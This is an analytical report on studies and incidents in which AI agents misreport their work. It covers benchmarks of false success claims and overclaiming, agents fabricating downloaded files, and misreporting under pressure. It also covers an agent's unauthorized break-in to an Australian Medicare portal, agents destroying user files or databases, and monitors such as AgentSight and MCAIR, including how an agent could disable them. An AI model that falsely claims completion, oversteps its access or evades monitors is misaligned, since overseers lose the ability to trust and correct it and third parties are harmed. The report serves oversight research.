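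None of these studies followed people for weeks while they reviewed an agent that was almost always right. Bainbridge's argument suggests that such reviewers would check less and less. The Dissanayake interviews give this some support, since one user stopped checking once the system was "doing a good job". Researchers could test this by inserting a few false reports into a long run of genuine ones during ordinary work and counting how many the reviewers catch.

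## Benchmarks that compare AI agents' reports with what they did

How closely people should check an agent's work depends on how often its reports are wrong. Researchers can measure that error rate in benchmarks, where they can inspect the final state.

### How the comparison works

Researchers usually give the agent a task and set a test of success that it can't see. When the agent stops, they take its last message, or a status it has set, as its claim. A program then checks the end state or examines the record of tool calls. Most runs end in one of four ways.

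| | Check passes | Check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent claims success | True success | False success |
| Agent reports failure | Underclaim | Honest failure |

Some runs don't fit the table because the agent's message is ambiguous or missing. In *CodeActionBench*, budget limits often ended an attempt before the agent gave its verdict.

A benchmark's checker can also be wrong. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026), an audit of the checkers in simulated robot benchmarks, reports that a checker can credit a robot that only passes through the right position. It can also reject a robot that completes the task in a way the instructions allow, which makes a correct claim of success look false. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites an analysis of 413 failed runs by one strong agent. In 79 of them the agent failed a criterion that the instructions didn't state, and in 19 the criterion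 contradicted the instructions. Together these make up 24% of the failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) separates such cases by labeling each recorded failure as the agent's fault, the checker's error, a broken task or unclear.

End-state checks also don't test how the agent reached that state. A refund can be correct even if the agent skipped a required identity check. Cao and colleagues, cited in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found that agents breached procedure in 27–78% of the successes recorded on a customer-service benchmark.

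### False success in customer service

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, by Laksh Advani of the University of Colorado, analyses 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a public benchmark in which agents handle a simulated customer's requests, such as flight changes and refunds. The runs came from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents succeeded in 8,146 runs and failed in 1,730.

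Advani sorted the failures by searching each closing message for two lists of phrases. One list contains claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and "all set". The other contains signs of an admitted failure or a handover, such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" and "shall I proceed". A message counts as a false success if it has phrases from only the first list, and it counts as an honest failure if it has phrases from only the second. Messages with both or neither count as ambiguous. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases.

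| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% |

The last three columns are shares of the failures. A human reader confirmed 92 of 100 false-success labels and 91 of 100 honest-failure labels. The reader did not check the ambiguous cases, some of which may also be false successes.

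The phrase lists can also label a true report as a false success. Suppose a customer asks for a cancellation that the airline's rules forbid, and the agent cancels the booking anyway. The run fails, but the message "your booking has been cancelled" is true. The human reader saw the whole run and could have caught such cases, so they are probably not common.

Telecom differs from the other two domains because the simulated customer can also act on the system, for example by checking whether a phone now works. If an agent wrongly says "fixed", the customer may immediately tell it that the problem remains. This could explain the 3%, but Advani treats it as a hypothesis because there is only one such domain, with only 15 false successes.

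False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. In the failed runs that Advani inspected, Qwen generated arguments that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

### What a "done" is worth

A user who reads "done" doesn't yet know whether the run failed, so the share of failures that end in a false claim isn't the figure they need. They need the share of claims that are false. If the agents announced every true success, and we leave out the ambiguous cases, this is

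616 ÷ (616 + 8,146) ≈ 7%

The same calculation gives about 11% for airline tasks, 12% for retail and 0.4% for telecom. The assumption about true successes has little effect on the 7% figure. In *CodeActionBench*, agents correctly announced between 88% and 98% of their successes, and using 88% would raise the 7% only to 8%. Counting all the ambiguous messages as claims of success would raise the 7% to 11%.

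Advani also studied AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps. They finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so there is no wording to interpret. Agents wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs that had a status.

The figure comes from a selected sample. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they never wrote "fail", so their status doesn't show the agent's own assessment. Including them would have raised the figure. Advani also excluded runs that stopped without a status. Counting those as failures without a false claim would have lowered the figure.

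In the two remaining designs, about 71% of the agents' 2,014 "success" claims were false, ten times the share on tau2-bench. Much of the difference comes from how often the agents succeeded. The AppWorld runs used older models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, and only 24% of the runs with a status succeeded, compared with 82% on tau2-bench. If the AppWorld agents had succeeded as often as those on tau2-bench and still called 75.8% of their failures successes, about 14% of their claims would have been false. Success claims can therefore become more trustworthy because an agent fails less often, even if it is no more honest about its failures.

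### Language models as judges

A common way to monitor agents is to have another language model read each transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges from 2024 and 2025 on 295 of the tau2-bench runs.

Each judge scored every run for how likely it was to be a failure. Advani evaluated these scores by their *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true success, with a tie counting as half. A judge that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect judge has an AUROC of 1.

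The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it couldn't see the agent's closing message. Checklists and step-by-step instructions didn't help. Three of the judges also received the benchmark's task specification, including the expected actions, and the best of them scored 0.63.

According to Advani, confident language misleads the judges. Three judges gave honest failures higher failure scores than false successes, by 0.27 to 0.36 on average, although the agents had failed in both. This shows that the judges took the agents' claims into account. But hiding the closing message raised Sonnet's score only from 0.58 to 0.64, so that message can't be the whole explanation. The judges may also have missed small differences between what the customer asked for and what the agent did, such as a refund to the wrong card.

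On AppWorld, the best judge had an AUROC of 0.54, but this result is weaker evidence than it looks. The test compared false successes with honest failures, and a perfect judge of completion would score 0.5 because it would label both "not completed".

Other studies have found much better judges.

- In *CUA-Universe* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate desktop software, a judge accepted 480 runs. People rated 475 of them full successes and the other five partial ones.
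- *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) compared four judges with people's verdicts on 100 runs. The most cautious judge passed only 2 of the 56 runs that people had failed.
- In *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 48 of 50 web-search results. It had the correct answers in front of it.

These tests included failures of every kind, while Advani's main test used only failures that the agent had presented as successes, which are harder to spot. The first two also took people's verdicts as the truth, so a fault that both the person and the judge missed would count as agreement. High agreement can be misleading when failures are rare. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, another judge checked whether the simulated user had behaved properly. It agreed with a person in 77% of cases, but always answering "pass" would have matched the person in 90%.

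### Simple classifiers

Advani also trained three classifiers that aren't designed to interpret the conversation. The simplest counts single words and two-word phrases, gives more weight to those that appear in few runs, and adds up a score. The second combines the same counts in decision trees. The third, a small language model that Advani trained further for this task, did no better than the other two.

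| What the classifier had to judge | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New runs, when it had seen other runs of the same tasks | 0.91–0.94 |
| Runs by a model it had not seen | 0.90–0.91 |
| Tasks it had not seen | 0.83–0.85 |
| Runs from a newer version of the benchmark | 0.73 |
| Retail runs after training on airline runs, or the reverse | 0.66–0.70 |

The classifiers did better than the judges mainly because they had learned from thousands of runs with known outcomes, while the judges had no such examples. The classifiers learned what false successes tend to look like in a particular setting, so their advantage shrinks when the setting changes, and it almost disappears in the last row. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought the simplest classifier back up to 0.79–0.83 but made the decision trees worse.

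Since the labels came from phrases in the closing message, a classifier might have learned only the phrase lists. Advani tested this by training one on everything except the closing message, and it scored nearly as well. The AppWorld classifier used only the sequence of tool calls and scored 0.95 on new tasks. But like the AppWorld judges, it had to distinguish false successes from honest failures, which an operator can already tell apart by reading the status.

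A company might send the most suspicious tenth of runs to a human reviewer. When the decision-tree classifier chose that tenth, it caught 72% of false successes, and half of the runs it flagged were false alarms. Advani gives 13% for the best judge, but the two figures come from different mixtures of runs. The published figures imply that nearly half of the runs in the judge's test were false successes, so flagging a tenth of the runs could catch only about a fifth of the false successes. Applying the judge's error rates to a mixture with 7% false successes gives roughly 16%, still far below 72%.

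However, the 72% is probably too high for new tasks. It fits the AUROC of 0.94 in the first row of the table. With the AUROC of 0.83 for unseen tasks, a classifier would typically catch a little under half.

Detection depends heavily on familiar patterns. In a further test, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of 50 honest failures as confident claims of success, which turned them into false successes. The classifier changed its verdict to "false success" in only 10 cases. All these classifiers rely on indirect signs rather than checking whether the refund exists.

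### Reviews of files that the agents never opened

An agent can also misreport work that changes nothing. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) introduced OverclaimBench, a benchmark in which agents review a folder of files and report how thoroughly they reviewed it. The record of an agent's tool use is close to a direct sensor for these claims, because the agent can read a file only through a tool.

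The five tasks were a security audit, a check of cloud infrastructure settings, a software release check, a review of 240 mathematical proofs, and a plan drawn from a software team's backlog. All were feasible, and the files fit within the context window of each of the main models. Each of 12 models did every task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused three of the tasks, leaving 1,140 runs in total.

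The researchers counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to it appeared in a tool's output. Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). A language model judge then compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files. The researchers had also planted defects in the files and checked whether the agents reported them.

| What the agent did and said | Runs | Share of incomplete runs | Planted defects missed |
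|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | – | 32.4% |
| Admitted that the review was incomplete | 152 | 19.6% | 76.8% |
| Didn't mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% | 58.2% |

Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups *misleading*, and together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs. But the explicit claims are much clearer cases. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. In a release check, GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but it didn't mention that it hadn't opened 85 of them. A careful reader might have noticed that the agent could compile a module without reading it.

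Models rank differently depending on whether we count explicit false claims or unmentioned gaps. Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in 10% of its incomplete runs but left the gap unmentioned in 66%. Claude Opus 5 made false claims in 59% of its incomplete runs and never left a gap unmentioned.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that touched every file (58.2% against 32.4%). They missed more because they left files unread. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read and only 1.8% of the others. The false claim matters because it gives the user no reason to look again. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, partly because many of these runs were proof reviews, whose defects were harder to find. The 1.8-fold difference may also be partly due to the tasks in which agents made false claims.

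When Smyth and colleagues had the judge assess each incomplete run eight times, a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. This consistency doesn't rule out errors that the judge makes every time, but the judge had an easier task than Advani's judges because it had the list of untouched files.

In a separate experiment of 1,200 runs, the researchers required or forbade six models to delegate parts of the review to subagents (agents that the main one starts). Requiring subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, and Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation doesn't improve honesty. A user would still have been better off with delegation, because misleading reports fell from about 46% of all runs to about 30%.

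These rates don't describe ordinary work, because Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading after finding that simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

### Broken tools and pressure

Other benchmarks make the task impossible, so any report of ordinary success must be false. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 such tasks, 40 of each of five types.

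| Obstacle | Behaviour measured | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool is broken | Answers without reporting the failure | 62.5% |
| The file lacks the information needed | Answers without reporting the gap | 76.4% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Uses the other file without saying so | 53.6% |
| There is no download tool | Doesn't report the failed download | 72.1% |
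| The file to download doesn't exist | Doesn't report that the download failed | 60.7% |

In the last type, the agents also wrote a fake file and passed it off as the download in 45% of runs. GPT-5 often wrote a substitute file, but always labelled it as synthetic.

The wording of the request strongly affected how often failures went unreported. Many tasks in the first two types required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three models, the rate of unreported failures fell by between 22 and 40 percentage points. An agent that may reply only with A, B, C or D cannot report that the file wouldn't open, so some of these failures reflect the required format as much as the agent. Telling the agents not to guess and to report problems reduced the rates by 33 to 48 points, but the rates remained between 25% and 50%.

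*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests how circumstances change an agent's reports. It uses 1,532 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair contain the same facts and tools, but one adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to go unchecked, or a conflicting goal. In one example of pressure, an editor warns that the agent could be replaced if a deadline is missed.

| Type of task | Average rate, neutral version | Average rate, version with inducement |
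|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 10% | 51% |
| Writing and testing code | 10% | 37% |
| Long tasks with changing facts | 31% | 87% |

These figures are averages over nine models. Claude Fable 5 did the judging, and it agreed with people on 97 of 100 sampled cases. Models that reported accurately in the neutral version didn't always do so under pressure. Grok 4.5, for example, misrepresented the facts in 3% of the neutral long tasks and in almost all of the long tasks with pressure.

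### Tests with no honest failures

In a much smaller test, one person ran a browser agent 160 times, with two models and four simple tasks. A program checked the page after each run. The agent falsely reported success 91 times and never reported a failure. Five other runs hit the step limit without reaching a conclusion.

Advani's 753 honest failures show that this result doesn't hold for agents in general. The customer-service agents often had an easy way to admit failure, such as handing the customer to a human, which Advani counted as honest. The browser agents could report failure too. When the tester logged one of the models out halfway through a task, it reported the problem in 18 of 20 extra runs. That problem is hard to miss because the login page suddenly reappears, whereas a wrong count of items on a page produces no error message.

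An earlier part of the same project shows how a false report can come from a mistake. Llama 3.3 logged in correctly and saw a "Logout" link, which it recognised as proof of success. It then clicked the link, which logged it out, and cited the "Login" link on the new page as its proof of success. This happened in 34 of 89 runs. Nobody else has repeated the test, and the company that hosted the model has since withdrawn the model.

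### Whether to call it deception

Guo and colleagues call the behaviour they measured deception. Their definition compares two verdicts on whether the agent achieved its goal *g*:

Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(*τ*, *g*)

Here Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, *R* is the agent's final report and *τ* is the full record of the run. Deception occurs when the task looks successful from the report but not from the record. By this definition, a technician who misreads a gauge and wrongly reports that a valve is shut has deceived the control room. In everyday use, deception also requires an intent to mislead, and Guo and colleagues accept that their effect can arise without that intent.

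Some evidence suggests that the agents had the facts in their context. In one of Guo and colleagues' logs, an agent searched for a drug dose, found nothing, and gave a specific dose anyway. But information in an agent's context doesn't always affect what it writes. Smyth and colleagues describe agents that read a faulty proof, restated the faulty step in its correct form, and certified that every step was justified. These agents seem to have missed the fault, since they had nothing to gain by hiding it.

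Xu and colleagues define deception as goal-directed, but they score only whether the agent misrepresented facts it had been given. Their paired tasks still give some evidence about motive, because the two versions of a task produce different rates of misreporting, while inability or inattention alone should produce similar rates. But the added text also changes what the agent appears to be asked to do. In one example of a conflicting goal, the agent's department requires it to keep an earlier conclusion and not reopen the review. An agent that complies may be following instructions.

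Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways that training could produce overclaiming. Graders may have rewarded convincing reports whether or not the agent had done the work. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported, so training never separated doing the work from claiming to have done it. The researchers didn't test either explanation, and neither requires an agent that wants to mislead anyone.

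A better test would ask the same agent, in a separate conversation with the same record, which files it had opened. If it listed them correctly there but still claimed a complete review in its report, inattention would be unlikely to explain the false claim. Monitors that read a model's internal activity might also help show whether the agent meant to mislead. This matters for oversight because an agent that aims to mislead has a reason to tamper with the tool record, which a careless agent would leave accurate. Until someone measures intent, "false success" and "overclaim" are the safer terms.

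## Session logs and incident reports from deployed AI agents

Unlike benchmarks, logs of real sessions cover ordinary work, but they rarely include a check of the system's final state. Anyone studying them usually has to infer a failure from what the user wrote next.

### Complaints in coding sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on 1,639 software projects. In about 12,200 sessions the agent ran inside a code editor, and in the rest it ran on the command line, where developers tend to hand over larger tasks.

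The researchers counted only episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant and the developer objected in the conversation. The language model GPT-5.4 read each session and proposed episodes, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, the same model removed episodes that the quotations didn't support, which left 16,118. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

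The agent misreported its own work in about 3,600 of the episodes (22.58%), for example by claiming success too early. One developer asked an agent to check that every part of a task was complete and working. The agent replied that all 10 items were in place. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error, because the database had no column for it.

Among the 1,504 episodes of all kinds with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91% and unprompted in 3%. But the study largely leaves out mistakes that an agent fixed before anyone complained, so the 3% probably understates how often agents catch their own errors.

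Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell, while the share that involved inaccurate self-reporting rose. False reports may nonetheless have become less common. For example, if episodes fell from 10 to 5 per hundred messages while the share rose from 20% to 25%, false reports would have dropped from 2 to 1.25 per hundred messages.

Command-line sessions became more common in the later months, which may explain part of both trends. They had fewer episodes per message than editor sessions (0.05 against 0.13), but a larger share of their episodes involved self-reporting (27% against 20%). When Tang and colleagues analysed the two kinds of session separately, the self-reporting share still rose in each, but neither rise was statistically significant.

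The study misses false reports that developers believed and those they noticed but handled themselves without comment. The 22.58% is therefore a share of complaints, so we can't compare it with false success rates from benchmarks, which are shares of failed runs.

Unnoticed failures can also distort the trend in logged incidents. Suppose agents make 100 false reports in one month and developers notice 40. The next month agents make another 100, but the developers have come to trust them and notice only 20. The log would show false reports falling by half, even though the agents had not changed.

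### Actions outside the log

The second pass rejected 13,778 of the 29,896 episodes from the first pass. The most common reason, in 35.68% of rejections (about 4,900), was that the first pass had marked an action as not done when the agent might have done it outside the log.

Many coding tools show file edits and commands separately from the chat, so an exported conversation may contain only the agent's messages. Such a log could end with "I've updated the file" and show no edit, whether or not the agent had made one. GPT-5.4 mistakenly took a missing record to mean that the agent had not acted, even though its instructions were to report only what it could observe directly in the conversation.

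In another 12.96% of rejections (about 1,800), the session had ended before the agent could finish. Together, these two reasons account for nearly half of the rejections and more than a fifth of everything the first pass proposed. A company that monitored its agents with the first pass alone would get thousands of accusations that its logs couldn't support. The hybrid train detection rules avoid this mistake by marking a section "unknown" when a train there stops reporting.

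Some of the 4,900 rejected findings may be false successes that no developer noticed, since rejecting a finding doesn't show that the agent did the work. If a fifth of them were, the number of false reports would rise from about 3,600 to 4,600, and their share of all episodes from 22.6% to 27%.

The researchers tested the second pass by giving it less detailed criteria, which made it accept more episodes. They reviewed 30 of the additional episodes and judged 27 false positives. This supports the stricter criteria, but the reviewers worked from the same incomplete logs, so they could judge only whether the evidence supported a claim. Tang and colleagues suggest saving snapshots of the project along with the conversation, to help explain failures whose cause isn't clear from the chat. A snapshot would also show whether the agent had edited the file.

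### Acting on a false record

A wrong record does more damage when an agent uses it to choose its next action. In July 2025, a user trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the files into a new subfolder. He later deleted his post about what happened, but Vanlightly retells it in *Remediation*, an article on recovering from agents' mistakes.

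| Step | Actual state | State the agent assumed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to create the subfolder, and the command fails | There is no subfolder | The subfolder exists |
| It moves the files there one at a time | The files are lost one at a time | The files are in the subfolder |
| It lists the original folder and finds no files | The files are gone | The move is complete |
| The user asks it to undo the changes | There is nothing to move back | The files are in the subfolder |

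The files were probably lost because some move commands, when the destination folder doesn't exist, rename the file to the folder's name instead. Each file moved this way gets the same name and overwrites the one before it, so only the last file is left.

The agent checked its work by looking at the original folder, which would be empty whether the move had succeeded or lost the files. Listing the new subfolder would have revealed the problem, and listing it before the first move would have saved every file.

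Each later command would have been reasonable if the subfolder had existed. In Leveson's terms, the agent's process model was wrong from the first step, and the agent then used it to plan the repair. The agent tried to reconcile its account with what was on the disk, producing what the user described as "a cascade of apologies". Vanlightly argues that an agent in this condition shouldn't attempt a repair, and that recovery may have to rely on backups and controls outside the agent.

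He also mentions a case from a few days earlier with the opposite error. An agent made by Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's production database, then told him that restoring it was impossible. Lemkin tried anyway and got his data back.

Both accounts come from users' own posts, and the Gemini one is now second-hand. Researchers who run their own agents can examine the machines. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with email accounts, a chat service, stored memory and control of their own virtual machines. For two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

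In several cases, agents reported completing a task when they had not. For example, agents reported deleting confidential information while the underlying data was still accessible. One agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email client without reliably verifying that the sensitive information was gone. Disabling a client normally leaves the messages on the mail server, so an agent can lose its access to email without deleting anything.

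These agents also kept notes in files that they could edit and consult later. If an agent wrote "deleted" in one of these files when the data was still there, the false record could mislead it long after the conversation ended.

By default, the software prompted each agent every 30 minutes to look for anything that needed attention, and hid the reply if there was nothing to report. But scheduled tasks often failed to run during the study, so an owner who received no message also couldn't tell whether the agent had found nothing or had never checked. FirstEnergy's operators had a similar problem when their alarm program stopped in 2003.

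Shapira and colleagues can't say how often such failures occur in normal use, because the participants were trying to cause them and the paper presents selected cases. But the researchers had access to the agents' machines and published the full chat logs, so their evidence that these contradictions happened is stronger than a user's complaint.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. It had trouble finding the figures and broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

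| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |

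The government's systems didn't detect the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI had records of the agent's run but didn't find the breach in them for almost eight weeks.

It did so only after the separate attack on the AI company Hugging Face led OpenAI to review its earlier training and evaluation runs, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). The review covered billions of runs and identified activity involving four Australian government organisations. Without the unrelated attack, the breach might have stayed hidden much longer.

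The next 29 days were a failure of reporting, because OpenAI knew about the breach and the government didn't. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

Part of the remaining delay was on the government's side. OpenAI had written to an address meant for security tips from the public, and staff didn't see the email until a daily check almost 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email was sent.

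### Records held by the developer

The government can confirm this timeline from 10 September onwards using its own correspondence, but only OpenAI can say when its staff found the breach. OpenAI admits in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models accessed the sites without authorisation, which is credible because a company has little reason to invent such an admission. Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability for itself, but this doesn't confirm everything the agent did with it.

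OpenAI's statements about what the agent didn't do are weaker evidence, because they depend on how complete OpenAI's records are and how well it searched them. In its email of 10 September, quoted by Information Age, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. By the end of the month, according to Anews, OpenAI was saying the model had accessed internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI may have found more evidence in the meantime, or may have used "credentials" differently in the two statements. Either way, someone who read only the first statement would have had the wrong impression.

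OpenAI's statement that the agent accessed no patient records has better support, because the evidence for it doesn't come only from OpenAI's own search. Australian officials said that the portal holds aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems that handle individual claims.

An agent's transcript may also be partly false. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated after the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

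The three investigators came from outside OpenAI and took no payment, apart from free use of its models for their analysis. But they had to request data from OpenAI and couldn't search its systems themselves. OpenAI set the range of dates, attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators state that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. The terms also excluded assessing the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, so the report can't show whether the company should have noticed the problem sooner.

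Wijk and colleagues started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided more, for a total of about 1,300, and they revised the report significantly. OpenAI's cooperation made the report much better, but a less willing company could have stopped at the first batch. The researchers acknowledge that, while editing, they didn't want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions.

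To test whether the transcripts were complete, the researchers looked in them for the actions matching 100 messages that agents had sent. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is a good check for accidental gaps, but OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so anything missing from both would go unnoticed.

The investigators also couldn't run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. After the Fort Totten collision, by contrast, investigators could test the faulty track circuit and find the power setting that caused the fault.

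A developer's account is easier to check in the Medicare case. If Services Australia kept the portal's server logs from June, its investigators can compare them with OpenAI's transcripts. If the two agreed, that would be strong evidence for OpenAI's account, since OpenAI doesn't control the agency's logs. When an agent misbehaves entirely inside its developer's systems, outsiders have no second record to compare with the developer's.

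## Tests of instruments that record what agents do

A company that runs an agent can get a second record of the agent's actions by measuring them outside the transcript. Suppose a shop's agent runs on the shop's own computer and has to refund £40 on order 1182 through an external payment service.

| Place to measure | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's framework (its harness) | The customer's request, the call to the refund tool and the reply "accepted" | Details of anything the agent does through a script, and what happens after the reply |
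| The operating system | The programs the agent starts, the files it opens and its connection to the payment service | What the payment service does with the request |
| The payment service | The refund's order number, amount and status | What the customer asked for |
| The model's internal activity | Patterns that often accompany false reports | Whether the refund exists |

The payment service's record is closest to the actual state, but detecting that the agent refunded the wrong order requires comparing that record with the customer's request, which is in the framework's log.

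### AgentSight

If the agent writes a script, refund.py, that contacts the payment service directly, the framework's log may show only that the agent ran a script. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that also records what the script does on the computer. The monitor uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small, restricted programs inside the core of the operating system.

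AgentSight collects the messages between the agent and its model, which it reads before encryption or after decryption. It also collects operating-system events, such as programs starting and files opening. It then links the two using three clues:

- Process ancestry: the agent's process started the script, directly or through another program.
- Timing: the script started soon after the model's response, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
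- Matching arguments: the name "refund.py" appears in both the response and the command.

A second language model reads the linked events and looks for anything suspicious.

Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slows an agent by having the coding agent Claude Code study a code repository, write code and compile software. They ran each task three times with AgentSight and three times without it. The average slowdown was 2.9%. For code writing the difference was only 1.1 seconds, and part of it could be chance, because there were only three runs of each kind and they published no measure of how much the runs varied.

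Three case studies provide the evidence that AgentSight detects problems. In one, hidden instructions in a web page made an agent send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model identified the attack. In the other two, an agent kept repeating a failed search, and six agents delayed each other by locking files. These cases show that the method can work, but they don't measure how often it misses problems or raises false alarms.

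### AgentLoupe

If the agent schedules refund.py to run at midnight, the computer's scheduler starts the script, so the script isn't a descendant of the agent's process. It also runs hours after the timing window has closed. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) follows such delayed effects by attaching labels to files and network connections.

When the agent sends a prompt to its model, AgentLoupe gives that exchange a number, such as 7. It also gives the label 7 to the files that the agent then writes, including the script and the schedule. At midnight, the process that opens these files gets the same label and passes it to its connection with the payment service, so an investigator can trace the connection back to the original exchange.

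The evidence again comes from two case studies. In one, an agent installed an hourly task that opened a connection for remote control of the computer, and AgentLoupe traced the connection to the request that caused it. In the other, one session left an instruction in a file and a later session carried it out. Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that it couldn't make either link, but they leave side-by-side tests of such cases for future work.

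Labels can also spread too far. If refund.py adds a line to the shop's sales log, the accounting program that reads the log may get the label too. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label with each independent prompt, and users can make labels expire. Too short an expiry time would presumably leave the midnight refund unlabeled. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often labels are wrong or missing.

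They also measured both monitors' slowdowns, using the average of five runs.

| Task | AgentSight, original test | AgentSight, Bao and colleagues' test | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling software | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| Average | 2.9% | 2.9% | 6.7% |

AgentLoupe's average overhead is therefore under 8%, as Bao and colleagues report. The two averages for AgentSight agree, although the tests used different computers, models and code.

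Neither monitor can follow the refund once the request leaves the shop's computer. Zheng and colleagues call AgentSight's measurement points "tamper-proof", but an agent with administrator rights could probably switch the monitor off, a possibility neither study tested.

### MCAIR

A false report might also leave signs inside the model. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for these signs in the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. They tested Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B-it, three models whose parameters are public.

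The agents worked on both solvable tasks and impossible ones, such as summarising a file that didn't exist. The impossible tasks came from Guo and colleagues' benchmark. For these, people judged whether each final report claimed or implied success.

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Completed the task and said so | 1,431 |
| Failed and admitted it | 839 |
| Failed but claimed or implied success | 940 |

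The detector, called a *probe*, calculates the risk that a report is false:

risk = σ(w · z + b)

Here z combines hidden states from the first step, the last few steps and the final report. Training on labelled runs sets the weights w and the constant b, and the function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The probe can also calculate a risk while the agent is still working.

On tasks left out of training, the probe's AUROC was 0.91–0.93, while the best language model judge for each agent scored 0.82–0.85. Unlike the judges, the probe had learned from labelled runs, as Advani's classifiers had. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe caught 83–88% of false reports, and 22–27% of its alarms were false.

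In those experiments, about 29% of all runs ended in a false report. If only 5% did and the probe's error rates stayed the same, roughly 70–75% of its alarms would be false.

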